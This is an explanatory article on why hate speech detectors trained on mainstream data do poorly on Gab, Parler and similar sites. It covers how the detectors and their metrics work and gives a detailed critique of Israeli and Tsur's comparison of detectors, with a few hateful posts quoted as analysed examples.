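# Hate speech detection on alternative social platforms and why mainstream classifiers fail

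## Alternative platforms, hate speech and how detectors work

Hate speech detection is the use of software to identify text that attacks people, or incites others against them, because of a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Large social platforms depend on it because their users write far more than moderators could read. Researchers have built most of their own detectors from posts on these platforms. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025), a review of 140 publications, found that Twitter was the main source of data, largely because researchers could easily access its posts before it became X. Few datasets came from sites such as Gab or the white supremacist forum Stormfront, where moderators remove little or no hate speech. Detectors built from mainstream posts miss much of the hate on those sites, where users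 write in code, coin words quickly and often express hate without slurs. The same detectors also do badly on randomly chosen tweets, so the difference in platform explains only part of the failure.

### The platforms and their users

An alternative platform is a social site or forum with little or no moderation of hate speech. Many of its users have lost accounts elsewhere. In *The rise of far right 'Alt-Tech'*, written for the British campaign group HOPE not hate, Mulhall (2022) distinguishes "bespoke" platforms, whose founders belonged to the far right or courted it, from "co-opted" ones, which far-right users took up because the owners removed so little. Gab is one of his examples of a bespoke platform, and Telegram is his main example of a co-opted one.

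Andrew Torba opened Gab as a private test in August 2016 and to the public in May 2017. It works much like Twitter, with short posts that others can repost, quote or answer. Torba allows whatever the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects, which includes most hate speech but not, for instance, true threats. According to *Antisemitism on Gab* (2025), a report by INACH, a network of groups that campaign against online hate, Gab stated in its terms of service in 2023 that it would not track hate speech or offer any specific way to report it. Gab removed none of the posts that volunteers for one of those groups reported from March 2022 onwards. The site is still running, but its size is uncertain. Michigan Public (2021) gave about 3.4 million registered users after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, while estimates of active users for 2022 are nearer 100,000.

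Parler followed in August 2018. Its founders, John Matze and Jared Thomson, thought that the big companies suppressed conservatives. The site took off in 2020 after Twitter began attaching warnings to President Trump's tweets, and by January 2021 more than 13 million people had joined. Matze told Fortune (2020) that three people policed the whole site and had a backlog of more than 7,000 violations. In its *Community Guidelines* (2020), Parler promised never to remove a post for the opinion in it and set out just two principles, one against crime and other unlawful acts and one against spam and bots.

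Amazon stopped hosting Parler in early 2021 because the site was unwilling to remove posts inciting violence (Fortune, 2023). Parler came back within weeks, went offline again in April 2023 when a new owner bought it, and was sold again that December. It was online in 2026. Parler's *Community Guidelines* (2025) are longer than the old ones and prohibit threats, incitement, pornography and hate groups. They still permit hate speech as such, and the company asks users to answer it with "counter-speech".

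4chan, an older platform, is an imageboard, a forum of short-lived threads built around pictures, where people can post without an account. Its politics board, /pol/ (for "Politically Incorrect"), dates from 2011 and is notorious for racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts. 4chan still operates, openly defying the British communications regulator, Ofcom, which has fined it £520,000 under the Online Safety Act. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* describes how 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered a renewed demand for payment with an AI-generated hamster. Byrne's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) reports that Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the regulator may at some point have to accept that it cannot recover such money. Byrne, who is 4chan's advocate, calls this defeat, but Ofcom conceded only that foreign courts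 could block collection.

Two of the sites that matter for detection are single-subject forums. Stormfront has served white supremacists since the 1990s. The Incels forum, which opened in 2017 after Reddit banned the community there, is for men who call themselves involuntary celibates and, very often, blame women for it. Unlike all of these, Telegram is a general messaging service. It had over a billion downloads by Mulhall's count in 2022, and most of its users have nothing to do with extremism. It became a hub for the far right because the company consistently failed to remove extremist channels. It has banned some, including that of the Goyim Defense League, an American neo-Nazi group, in February 2023. INACH's volunteers then noticed more antisemitic comments on Gab.

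According to Israeli and Tsur's *Free speech or Free Hate Speech?* (2022), Parler and Gab attracted conspiracy theorists, extremists, free-speech advocates, political activists and users whom mainstream platforms had suspended. Politicians and broadcasters encouraged the move. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, told his Twitter followers in June 2020 that he was proud to join Parler. Most users do not appear to post hate. Using a detector that they had adapted to each site and set cautiously, Israeli and Tsur estimated that about 14% of Parler users and 19% of Gab users had shared at least one hateful post.

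Not everyone who joined an alternative platform left the mainstream ones. Mitts (2021), in *Banned*, searched Twitter for the screen names of 93,004 Gab users and found active accounts for 30,444, about a third. The true share is probably higher, because this method misses people who use different names on the two sites. Mulhall reports that the British fascist group Patriotic Alternative recruited on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, used Telegram and smaller video sites for organising and for more extreme material, and deliberately changed its tone between the two groups of platforms. This is an observation without measurements, but if the habit is common, a detector trained on a person's tweets could still perform poorly on what the same person writes on Telegram.

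### What counts as hate speech

Yin and Zubiaga's (2021) survey, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, defines hate speech as speech that directly attacks a group, or promotes hatred of it, because of a real or perceived aspect of identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. An attack on one person counts if the person's identity is the reason for it. The survey treats "offensive language" as an umbrella term for rude and profane speech that includes hate speech. Many datasets use "offensive language" more narrowly and ask annotators to choose between hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither. The narrow sense is more useful for judging detectors, since the most common confusion is between hatred and mere swearing. "This damn bus is late again, you idiot" is offensive language. Telling the driver that people of his religion are too stupid to drive is hate speech,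 even though it contains no swearing.

Many posts are harder to label, such as "Close the border. We have enough criminals already." Closing a border is a policy that anyone may argue for. The remark about criminals names nobody, but most readers will understand it to mean that migrants are criminals, which is an attack on people for where they come from. An annotator who follows Yin and Zubiaga's definition and gives weight to the word "directly" could let the post pass. Mitts uses a broader definition, which covers expressions of prejudice and even long narratives about an out-group's supposed bad behaviour, and an annotator using it would probably mark the post as hateful. Both annotators would have applied their definitions correctly. A detector trained on one annotator's labels would then be marked wrong on this post when tested against the other's, even though it had done what it was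 trained to do.

Shahi and Majchrzak found no common understanding of hate speech across the publications they reviewed. Lists of protected characteristics also differ, and some include caste, disability or serious disease.

### From term lists to language models

The simplest detector is a term list, which flags every post that contains at least one of the slurs on it. Israeli and Tsur used 68 explicit terms that earlier researchers had picked by hand from HateBase, a multilingual vocabulary of hate terms. A list takes little computation, and anybody can see why it flagged a post. But it also flags victims' complaints that quote a slur, and it misses hateful posts written in ordinary words.

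A support vector machine, or SVM, replaces the yes-or-no list with weights. In its usual form for this task, it represents a post by how many times each word occurs, ignoring order, and computes a score:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the count of one word, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. The SVM labels a post hateful if its score is positive. Suppose training produces a weight of +1.4 for "vermin", +0.2 for "they", −0.3 for "my", −1.1 for "garden", zero for "are", "in" and "not", and b = −1.0. The post "they are vermin" then scores 0.2 + 0 + 1.4 − 1.0 = +0.6, and the SVM flags it. "Vermin in my garden" scores 1.4 + 0 − 0.3 − 1.1 − 1.0 = −1.0 and passes.

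The weights come from labelled examples. Training looks for the weights that leave the widest gap between hateful and harmless posts, while allowing some posts on the wrong side with a penalty. It minimises ½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢsᵢ), where yᵢ is +1 for a hateful post and −1 for a harmless one, sᵢ is that post's score, and C sets the size of the penalty. In the toy example, "They are not vermin" gets the same +0.6 as the insult, because "not" has no weight and word order doesn't affect the score. "They are parasites" scores 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 and passes as harmless if no training post contained the word "parasites".

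BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018, partly addresses both problems. Google trained it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a very large body of general text (books and Wikipedia, for the original model) with some of the words blanked out, and adjusts its weights until it predicts the missing words well. This needs no labels. The pretrained network turns each word, or fragment of a rare word, into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "vermin" gets different numbers in a sentence about gardens than in a sentence about a people.

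A developer then fine-tunes BERT by adding a small output layer, which converts BERT's numbers for the whole post into a probability between 0 and 1, and using labelled posts to adjust all the weights so that the probabilities move closer to the labels. Since "parasites" and "vermin" appear in similar contexts in general text, a fine-tuned BERT has some chance of flagging "they are parasites" even if its labelled posts included "vermin" but not "parasites".

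What the model learns in fine-tuning still depends on the labelled posts. Israeli and Tsur tested two ready-made detectors on Parler and Gab that had been fine-tuned on different data. One, deHateBERT, was fine-tuned on 96,300 pieces of text from Twitter and Stormfront, 15.6% of them hateful. The other, Twitter-roBERTa, is built on a BERT variant and was fine-tuned on 13,000 tweets, 40% of them hateful.

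Users of a scoring service don't have to train a model themselves. They send text over the internet to a company's model, which returns a score. Researchers have used the Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, more than any other such service. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, a broader category than hate speech because it includes rudeness that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Google will close it at the end of 2026. Users of a scoring service cannot inspect the model or retrain it on posts from Gab, and the company may change the model between studies.

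A large language model can classify posts from instructions instead of training examples. The user writes out a rule, adds the post, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg does this with CoPE, a model that the company Zentropi built for reading policies. He paired 29 versions of nine platforms' written rules with a set of test statements. For each pairing, CoPE returned yes or no with a confidence, and Karg treats answers below 65% as borderline. This approach is appealing because changing a definition takes one edited paragraph, whereas a fine-tuned BERT would need thousands of new labels.

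But the model's answers depend heavily on the wording it is given. Snapchat bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include religion and immigration status. Applying several versions of that short rule, CoPE removed a statement criticising immigration policy and, under one version, another criticising a religion's teaching, with confidence of up to 79%. Karg had written both as examples of speech that should stay up. He also found that asking the model two questions at once changed its answers, so he asks them one at a time. Vague rules cause similar trouble for people, as with the post about the border.

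### Measuring a detector

Most of these detectors give each post a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful. At a threshold of 0.7, a detector flags 80 posts, of which 60 are hateful. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 60/80, or 75%. Recall, the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, is 60/100, or 60%. The detector raises 20 false alarms and misses 40 hateful posts.

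F1 combines precision and recall into a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. Accuracy is a poor measure in comparison. This detector is right about 940 of the 1,000 posts (the 60 it correctly flagged and the 880 it correctly passed), or 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

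Many papers report a macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless posts. Harmless posts are easy to classify here, with an F1 of about 97%, which raises the macro average to about 82%. The same detector can look mediocre or quite good depending on which F1 a paper reports, and scores from two papers are comparable only if they use the same one.

Moving the threshold trades precision for recall. The detector in the example might behave like this:

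| Threshold | Posts flagged | Hateful among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 19% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 80% | 53% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 18% |

The precision-recall curve plots a detector's precision against its recall at every possible threshold. A better detector keeps its precision high as recall increases. Average precision is the area under the curve, calculated by multiplying each increase in recall by the precision at that step and adding the products. Using only the four rows of the table, this gives 0.19 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.59. A real calculation uses every distinct score as a threshold, so it has many more steps. A detector that scored posts at random would get an average precision of about 0.10 on these posts, equal to the share that are hateful.

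A term list such as HateBase only checks whether a post contains a listed word, so it has no threshold to adjust. Israeli and Tsur could therefore plot HateBase only as a single point beside the other detectors' curves. A language model that answers only yes or no has the same limitation unless it also returns a confidence.

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful, even if the detector stays the same. The example assumed 10%, but Israeli and Tsur's cautious estimates are 3.29% for Parler and 2.13% for Gab. If 30 posts in 1,000 are hateful, the detector still catches 60% of them, which is 18, and still raises a false alarm on about one harmless post in 45, which is now about 22. Precision falls from 75% to 45%. Most datasets are rich in hate, so a detector tested on one will have higher precision than the same detector run on every post.

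### Who runs a detector where the owner wants none

Gab's owners do not want to detect hate speech, and 4chan's show little interest in doing so. The pressure to detect it comes from outside, and for Parler it came from Apple. Apple requires social networking apps to meet a standard for vetting content (Anchorage Daily News, 2021), and it removed Parler's app in January 2021 after the Capitol riot. Parler got back into the App Store that May by hiring Hive, a company that sells AI moderation. According to Engadget's *Parler returns to the App Store*, iPhone users would not see posts that the system labelled "hate", but people on Android or the web could click through to them. Parler's policy chief suggested calling the iPhone version "Parler Lite or Parler PG". The company's 2025 guidelines still provide for a "Web-Only Filter" to satisfy app stores. Gab fought its removal instead. Google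 had dropped Gab's app in August 2017 for lack of moderation, according to Encyclopedia.pub, and Gab sued Google, then gave up the suit to lobby Congress.

Researchers also use detectors to measure how much hate speech people post. Mitts wanted to know whether suspending people from Twitter makes them more hateful elsewhere. She had assistants label a random sample of 124,000 Twitter and Gab posts, then used the labels to train a separate Naive Bayes classifier for each kind of hate. Like the SVM above, these classifiers add up evidence word by word. She then followed users who had accounts on both sites and found that hate speech on Gab rose among those Twitter suspended, compared with those it did not. If the classifiers missed a constant share of hate speech, the measured difference would be smaller than the real one, but this error could not create a difference where there was none. A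 more serious problem is that suspended users might change their vocabulary as well as their mood, because the classifiers' errors would then change at the same time as the hate speech she was measuring.

Campaign groups also count hate speech, often by hand, but they might want software because there are so many posts. INACH's volunteers collected 2,340 antisemitic items from Gab in nearly three years. The Gab archive that Israeli and Tsur used holds almost eight million posts, excluding replies, from the site's first year and a half.

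Police want to find dangerous people, and hate speech is at best a clue. The man who murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in October 2018 had written openly antisemitic posts on Gab. His last message, minutes before he opened fire, ended "Screw your optics, I'm going in." It contains no slur and names no religion, so a hate speech detector given only that post would have had little evidence to flag it. False alarms also do more harm in police work. Israeli and Tsur, who classify whole accounts as well as posts, warn that a program can wrongly mark people as hate mongers, and they advise keeping a human in the loop. An investigator with time to read fifty posts a day would want a high threshold and would accept the low recall that comes with it.

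Mainstream platforms may have the largest stake in detecting hate speech from alternative platforms, since many of the same people post on both. Mulhall argues that far-right activists want to stay on the big platforms if they can, because the audiences and potential recruits are there. Moderators at X or Facebook who understood the language of Gab or /pol/ would be better able to recognise it when it appeared on their own sites.

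## The comparison of detectors on Parler and Gab

In 2022 Israeli and Tsur compared four ready-made detectors with models they had fine-tuned on posts from Parler and Gab, one for each site. The fine-tuned models did clearly better. In their preprint, *Going Extreme* (2022), they concluded that all the ready-made detectors fail to identify "nuanced and novel manifestations of hate speech" on Parler. They left that sentence out of the published version six months later, though in the abstract they still attribute the poor results to the changing ways in which people express hate. The experiment is good evidence that ready-made detectors do worse on these posts than a model trained on similar posts, but much weaker evidence about why.

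### The Parler posts

Israeli and Tsur wanted people to label about 10,000 posts from an archive of Parler that other researchers had published. The archive runs from August 2018 to January 2021 and holds about 183 million posts, replies and reposts by 4.08 million of the site's 13.25 million users. At the rate of hate they later estimated for the site, a random sample of 10,000 would have included only about 330 hateful posts, which is few for training a model. So they used a pretrained hate speech model, which they do not name, to estimate how likely each post was to be hateful, and stratified their sample by those estimates. They included only English posts of at least ten characters and left out replies, reposts and anything with a link.

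The annotators were 112 students, more than half of them graduate students. Israeli and Tsur trained them to recognise different types of hate speech, including coded language. Each student rated 300 posts from 1 (not hate) to 5 (extreme or explicit hate), seeing only the text, without the author's name or the surrounding conversation. Three students rated each post.

The students agreed 72% of the time. People who rate at random also agree sometimes, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

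kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Israeli and Tsur give a kappa of 0.44, which together with the 72% agreement implies that chance agreement was 50%, since (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. The students' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. This is common for hate speech, but it limits how well any detector can score against their labels.

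Israeli and Tsur first removed the posts, about 7%, on which the three students had given three different ratings or ratings more than two points apart. They labelled a post hateful if its average rating was above 3 and not hateful if it was below 3, and dropped posts that averaged exactly 3. This left 3,224 hateful posts and 6,053 others, so 35% of the labelled posts are hateful. The threshold for "hateful" is fairly low, since a post rated 3, 3 and 4 passes it even though two of the three students chose the middle of the scale. Removing contested posts makes the test easier for every detector, because people disagree most about the hardest cases.

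### The Gab posts

For Gab they did no new labelling and pooled three existing sets, 42,100 posts in all, of which 7,700 (18.4%) are hateful.

The largest dataset, the Gab Hate Corpus, supplied 27,500 posts. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari et al., 2022) describes how at least three annotators labelled each post, using a scheme drawn from law, psychology and sociology that covers both dehumanising and violent speech. The posts are a random sample from Gab, and few are hateful. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin et al., 2020) counts a post as hate if annotators marked it as degrading people or calling for violence. In its training portion, 2,027 of 24,353 posts, about 8%, met that test.

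Another 9,500 posts came from Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*. They searched Gab's posts from October 2018 for hate keywords and kept the whole conversation around each match. Three paid workers marked the hateful posts in each conversation using Facebook's definition of hate speech, and the majority decided each label. Of the 33,776 posts, 14,614 (43%) were labeled hateful. Israeli and Tsur describe all their Gab sets as samples from an archive that ends in January 2018, which cannot be right for posts written in October 2018. They also don't explain why they used only 9,500 of the posts. The last 5,000 came from a 2021 study by Tsur with Eyal Arviv and Simo Hanouna.

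If the Gab Hate Corpus posts were hateful at about the rate Kennedy, Jin and colleagues found, they supplied roughly 2,500 of the 7,700 hateful posts. The other two thirds would then have come from the two smaller sets, which make up only a third of the data. Much of the hate in the Gab test would therefore come from conversations that Qian and colleagues found by searching for hateful words, which affects how to interpret the term list's result.

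### The detectors

Nobody outside Google can inspect Perspective, but the other ready-made detectors have a documented history, and some of their weaknesses are unrelated to Parler or Gab.

Aluru, Mathew and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, assembled deHateBERT's English data from six public datasets, five from Twitter and one from Stormfront, and trained on 70% of the text. Stormfront contributed 10,944 sentences, 1,196 of them hateful. Where a dataset had a separate label for abusive or offensive posts, they discarded those posts and kept only "hate speech" and "normal". This made the distinction cleaner in training but removed many of the examples from which a model could learn that a vulgar post need not be hateful. Such a model would probably raise false alarms on Parler and Gab, where swearing is common. Even on new text from the same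 six sources, their best English model had a macro-averaged F1 of only 0.71.

In *TweetEval*, Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) built Twitter-roBERTa by continuing RoBERTa's pretraining on 60 million unlabelled tweets, then fine-tuning it on labelled tweets for several tasks, including hate speech detection. Israeli and Tsur's figure of 13,000 tweets includes the validation and test sets; the training set had 9,000. Its labels cover hate against only immigrants and women, so they would not have taught the model to recognise even open antisemitism. A slightly different selection of the same tweets supplied more than a third of deHateBERT's hateful examples, so the two models' training data partly overlaps.

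Barbieri and colleagues found that Twitter-roBERTa's macro-averaged F1 on hate speech was 77.8 on validation tweets but only 52.3 on test tweets. Labelling tweets by coin flip would score about 50 on a set with a similar share of hate. An SVM trained on the same tweets fell from 73.1 to 36.7. The organisers of the original competition had collected the two sets at different times, and the topics had changed. Because Twitter-roBERTa did little better than guessing on the Twitter test set, it is a poor measure of how much harder hate speech is to detect on Parler.

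The fourth rival detector is the list of 68 HateBase terms. HateBase says its full lexicon holds several thousand terms in many languages. Its software finds new examples by searching public sources for terms already in the lexicon, so that search alone will not discover a word nobody has added. The 68 terms are all explicit and come only from the English part, so the test covers only a small selection of HateBase. Most are slurs against particular groups, but at least one is a vulgar word for women that many people use as a general insult.

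Israeli and Tsur compared these detectors with DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. They fine-tuned one copy on the Parler labels and another on the Gab labels, each time using 60% of the posts for training, 20% for validation, and 20% for testing. That gives roughly 5,600 training posts and 1,850 test posts for Parler, and 25,000 training posts and 8,400 test posts for Gab.

### The results

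On both sites the precision-recall curve of the fine-tuned model lies above those of Perspective, deHateBERT and Twitter-roBERTa. The published version also gives figures for the fine-tuned models, measured at the high score thresholds that Israeli and Tsur chose for later use:

| | Parler | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of labelled posts (chance precision) | 35% | 18% |
| Score needed to count as hateful | 0.95 | 0.90 |
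| Weighted precision | 0.801 | 0.902 |
| Weighted recall | 0.811 | 0.903 |
| Accuracy of a program that never flags anything | 65% | 82% |

These figures are less impressive than they look because they are weighted averages over hateful and harmless posts, and the harmless majority counts for more. Weighted recall equals accuracy, since weighting each class's recall by its share of posts and adding the results gives the share of all posts that the model classified correctly. The fine-tuned model classified about 81% of Parler posts and 90% of Gab posts correctly, which is about 16 and 9 percentage points better than a program that flags nothing.

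A reader also can't tell from the averages how many hateful posts the model finds, which would matter a great deal to a moderator. On a test set in which 18.4% of posts are hateful, the Gab figures would fit a detector that finds 54% of the hateful posts with a precision of about 90% and one that finds 72% with a precision of about 74% equally well.

There are only curves for the rival detectors, so anyone who quotes a value for Perspective or deHateBERT on these posts has estimated it by eye from a graph. Any such precision should be compared with the chance precision in the table, which is just below the lowest mark on each graph's precision axis (0.4 for Parler and 0.2 for Gab). A precision of 45% would be 2.5 times chance on Gab but only 1.3 times chance on Parler.

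The term list gave the most surprising result. On Gab it had high precision and moderate recall, and Israeli and Tsur report that it beat every transformer model (the family that includes BERT) except their own. Those models certainly include deHateBERT and Twitter-roBERTa, but it is unclear whether they include Perspective, because Google keeps its design private. On Parler, the list's precision and recall were both far lower.

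The different share of hateful posts cannot explain this collapse, because Parler's labelled posts contain more hate, which should have raised the list's precision there. If the list flagged 40% of hateful posts and 2% of harmless ones on both sites, for example, its precision would be about 82% on Gab and 91% on Parler. For precision to fall, the list must have flagged a larger share of the harmless posts on Parler, a smaller share of the hateful ones, or both.

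### Whether Parler's language caused the failure

Israeli and Tsur's explanation can be written out as a short argument:

1. Detectors trained on other data did badly on the Parler test posts.
2. A model fine-tuned on Parler posts did well on them.
3. So the ready-made detectors lacked something that the Parler training posts could teach.
4. What they lacked was familiarity with hate that is coded, new or subtle.

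The experiment measured the first two steps, and the third follows reasonably from them. The fourth needs separate evidence, because a model trained on Parler posts also learns which topics people discuss there, how often posts are hateful, and what this group of students meant by "hate".

The evidence in the preprint is a table of eight sample posts. Several show what Israeli and Tsur have in mind. One warns readers about what "(((they)))" want to take from them, using the triple parentheses with which antisemites mark someone as Jewish. Others are overt, such as one that combines a slur for Jews with an insult about their noses and another that is an obscene tirade against Muslims. The last accuses "DemonKKKrats" of loving rape and murder, and the table lists its target as Democrats. Political affiliation is not a protected characteristic in most definitions of hate speech, so a detector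 that did not flag this post would be right by those definitions. It would still be counted as wrong if the students had marked the post as hateful.

*Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (Schneider, Shouei and colleagues, 2023) found that this was not an isolated case. Schneider and colleagues randomly sampled 276 posts that the students had given the top rating of 5 and sorted them by target: Jews, Muslims, gay people, Black people, politicians, or other. Most fell under politicians or other. Since "other" would also include hatred of women or immigrants, the share that is not hate speech is uncertain. Even so, Schneider and colleagues doubted the labels enough to try a stricter cut-off. A detector built to find hatred of immigrants and women would correctly ignore abuse of politicians on any platform. The term list would miss most of it too, because it consists mainly of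 slurs against groups, and that alone could account for much of its lost recall on Parler.

The fine-tuned model did not have this problem, because the same students labelled its training and test posts. If they tended to rate angry posts about Democrats as hate, the model could learn that tendency and score higher on the test as a result. It is reasonable to train a detector on certain annotators' labels if the aim is to follow their judgement. But the gap between the fine-tuned model and the others reflects both what it learned about Parler's language and what it learned about the students' standards, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

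The sampling method can also make equally good detectors look different. In a hypothetical archive of a million posts, a pretrained model gives high scores to 20,000, of which half are hateful, and low scores to the other 980,000, of which 1% (9,800) are hateful. Over the whole archive, the model has a precision of 50% and a recall of 51%. If researchers draw 5,000 posts from the high scorers and 5,000 from the low scorers, their sample contains 2,500 hateful posts with high scores and 50 with low ones. On this sample, the model's precision is still 50%, but its recall rises to 98%. A second detector with the same precision and recall over the archive, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would have a precision of 94% and a recall of 51% on the sample.

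Israeli and Tsur don't say which model guided their sampling or how many posts they drew at each level, so nobody can tell which detectors the sampling helped or hurt. The sample probably includes an unusual number of harmless posts that a machine would mistake for hateful ones because they contain insults and similar words, and these would lower the precision of a term list. It probably also has too few hateful posts that a machine would mistake for harmless ones, especially coded posts. If so, the labelled Parler posts contain less coded hate than Parler does, and coded language is less likely to explain the ready-made detectors' poor results on them than the preprint's conclusion suggests. The Gab posts came from random sampling and keyword searches instead. Qian and colleagues selected conversations because they contained hateful words, which are what the list looks for, and this may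 also help explain why the list did so well there.

The list's two results also come from different years. The Gab posts date mostly from 2016 to 2018, while the Parler archive runs to January 2021 and so includes the pandemic and a presidential election. One of the preprint's sample posts links immigrants to the "CHINA virus", a reference that would have made no sense in 2018. Israeli and Tsur see the time gap as an advantage because it lets them check whether detectors still work on later material. But a difference between the two sites may also be due to the difference in period. Twitter-roBERTa's fall from 77.8 to 52.3 between two sets of tweets shows how much a change of period and topic can lower a score even when the platform stays the same.

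deHateBERT performed poorly even though about 11% of its training text came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. This counts against the simplest explanation, that detectors fail because their developers trained them only on mainstream posts. The evidence is not strong, because Stormfront supplied only 8% of the hateful examples, and its vocabulary is probably quite different from that of Trump supporters on Parler. A model trained only on Stormfront would have been a better test.

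The comparison also lacks an SVM. Israeli and Tsur compared a transformer fine-tuned on Parler posts with Perspective, a word list, and transformers that other people had fine-tuned on other data. Without a simple word-counting model trained on the same Parler posts, it is unclear how much of their model's advantage came from the Parler labels and how much from BERT's better use of context. If coded and subtle hate were the main difficulty, context should matter a lot, and an SVM should do much worse than BERT even after training on Parler.

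Qian and colleagues trained several detectors on their Gab posts and tested them on other posts from the same collection. An SVM that used single words and pairs of words had an F1 of 88.6, and the best neural network, which started from pretrained word vectors, had 89.6. On their Reddit posts, the same two detectors scored 75.7 and 76.9. Labels from Gab were evidently enough for a simple model to do very well there, although Qian and colleagues' keyword search had probably made the task easier by bringing in so many posts with slurs. Their neural networks also predate the use of BERT for hate speech detection, so the comparison doesn't show whether BERT would have done better.

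Israeli and Tsur did not sort the detectors' errors by type, so the errors cannot show why the detectors failed. They could have taken the hateful posts that Perspective or deHateBERT missed and counted how many used a code, a new word, a stereotype without a slur, or none of these. If a third of all the hateful posts were coded but two thirds of the missed ones were, coded language would be a plausible cause. Other researchers compared an SVM, Perspective and versions of BERT on implicit hate in 2021, and detectors have also been tested on random samples of tweets, but these studies used different posts and annotators. The most useful experiment would have the same students rate both tweets and Parler posts, so that the definition of hate stayed the same while the platform changed. Israeli and Tsur leave a comparison with a traditional platform such as Twitter to future work.

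### How well a model trained on Parler does

Schneider and colleagues also fine-tuned their own BERT model on the students' labels. Its scores give a better idea of what such a detector can do, because they are for the hateful posts alone. With the same cut-off of 3, their first version had a precision of 62%, a recall of 49% and an F1 of 55%. They then gave more weight during training to errors on hateful posts, the rarer class, which lowered precision to 59% but raised recall to 76% and F1 to 66%. When they required an average rating above 4 instead, no version had an F1 higher than 41%, probably in part because so few posts were left to learn from.

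These results are lower than Israeli and Tsur's averages suggest, though the two tests differ. Schneider and colleagues' hateful posts (31.85%) and harmless posts (68.15%) together make up all 10,121 posts in the labelled file, so Schneider and colleagues seem to have kept the contested posts that Israeli and Tsur removed and counted them as harmless. This makes their test harder and probably more realistic. Even after training on Parler, the better of the two models was wrong on about 40% of the posts it flagged and missed about a quarter of the hateful ones.

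They also looked at which words drove some of the decisions. The model flagged one post that attacks nobody, "Once again, life has let me down", and the words "let" and "down" counted against it. A single example proves little, but it suggests that a model fine-tuned on angry political posts can learn to flag a bad mood as well as hatred. Training on translated and retranslated copies of the posts, which gives a model the same content in different words, did not improve the F1 score.

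### From posts to platforms

Israeli and Tsur wanted the classifier mainly to measure how common hate speech was on the two platforms. They ran the fine-tuned models over both archives and counted a post as hateful only if its score exceeded 0.95 on Parler or 0.90 on Gab. This gave estimates of 3.29% hateful posts on Parler and 2.13% on Gab. On Parler, 65.5% of the hateful posts were replies, though replies make up only 46.2% of the archive. The training posts included no replies, however. A reply like "send them all back" can be hateful or innocent depending on what it answers, and the students had no practice labeling such cases, nor was the model trained on them.

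The estimates also depend heavily on the threshold. Schneider and colleagues trained their own model on the same labels as Israeli and Tsur, but it classed 17% of about 800,000 Parler posts as hate speech, five times Israeli and Tsur's figure. They had chosen a model that misses few hateful posts, accepting more false alarms. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless posts in the labelled set. At that rate, false alarms alone would have exceeded 17% of the 800,000 posts, so the rate there must have been lower. But without a labelled random sample from Parler, nobody knows how many of the flagged posts were hateful. The lower estimate has the same weakness, because false alarms and misses cancel out only by luck.

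Classification errors grow when researchers count users instead of posts. Israeli and Tsur found at least one hateful post from 13.95% of Parler users and 18.58% of Gab users, although Gab has less hate per post. The difference between users may be real, but the archives also contain more than three times as many items per user for Gab as for Parler, and people who post more have more chances to be flagged. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless post in a hundred, someone who wrote 100 harmless posts would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

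To find the people who spread hate most, Israeli and Tsur set a higher bar and then used the network of reposts. Accounts with ten or more posts above the threshold became "seeds" with a hate score of 1, and all others started at 0. In each of three rounds, every account that was not a seed took on a weighted average of its own score and the scores of those it had reposted:

new score of A = (A's posts × A's score + Σ A's reposts of B × B's score) / (A's posts + all A's reposts)

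Suppose a woman has written four harmless posts and reposted a seed account six times. Her score rises to 0.6 after the first round, 0.84 after the second and about 0.94 after the third, which is near the top of the scale, though she has written nothing hateful. The score is a reasonable guess about where her sympathies lie, but only a guess. Earlier versions of the method let the seeds' scores drop if they reposted harmless accounts, but Israeli and Tsur kept them fixed at 1.

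The modified method had a precision of 90% and a recall of 54% on 798 Gab users whom other researchers had labelled by hand, compared with 95% and 34% for the older version. The modified method missed nearly half of the hateful users in that set but was usually right about those it flagged. The comparison included no labelled Parler users, so the method's accuracy there is unknown.

Israeli and Tsur called the accounts in the top quartile of scores "hate mongers". On Parler these are 16.1% of active users and produce 41% of the content; on Gab they are 10% and produce 71%. They also have more followers, with a median of 121 on Parler against 15 or fewer for the other groups. Part of the difference in activity follows from the method, because a person has to post a lot to collect ten hateful posts. Someone who wrote 1,000 harmless posts would reach ten if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of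 them. In the preprint, Israeli and Tsur acknowledge that a simple count is crude and suggest averaging over each user's posts instead.

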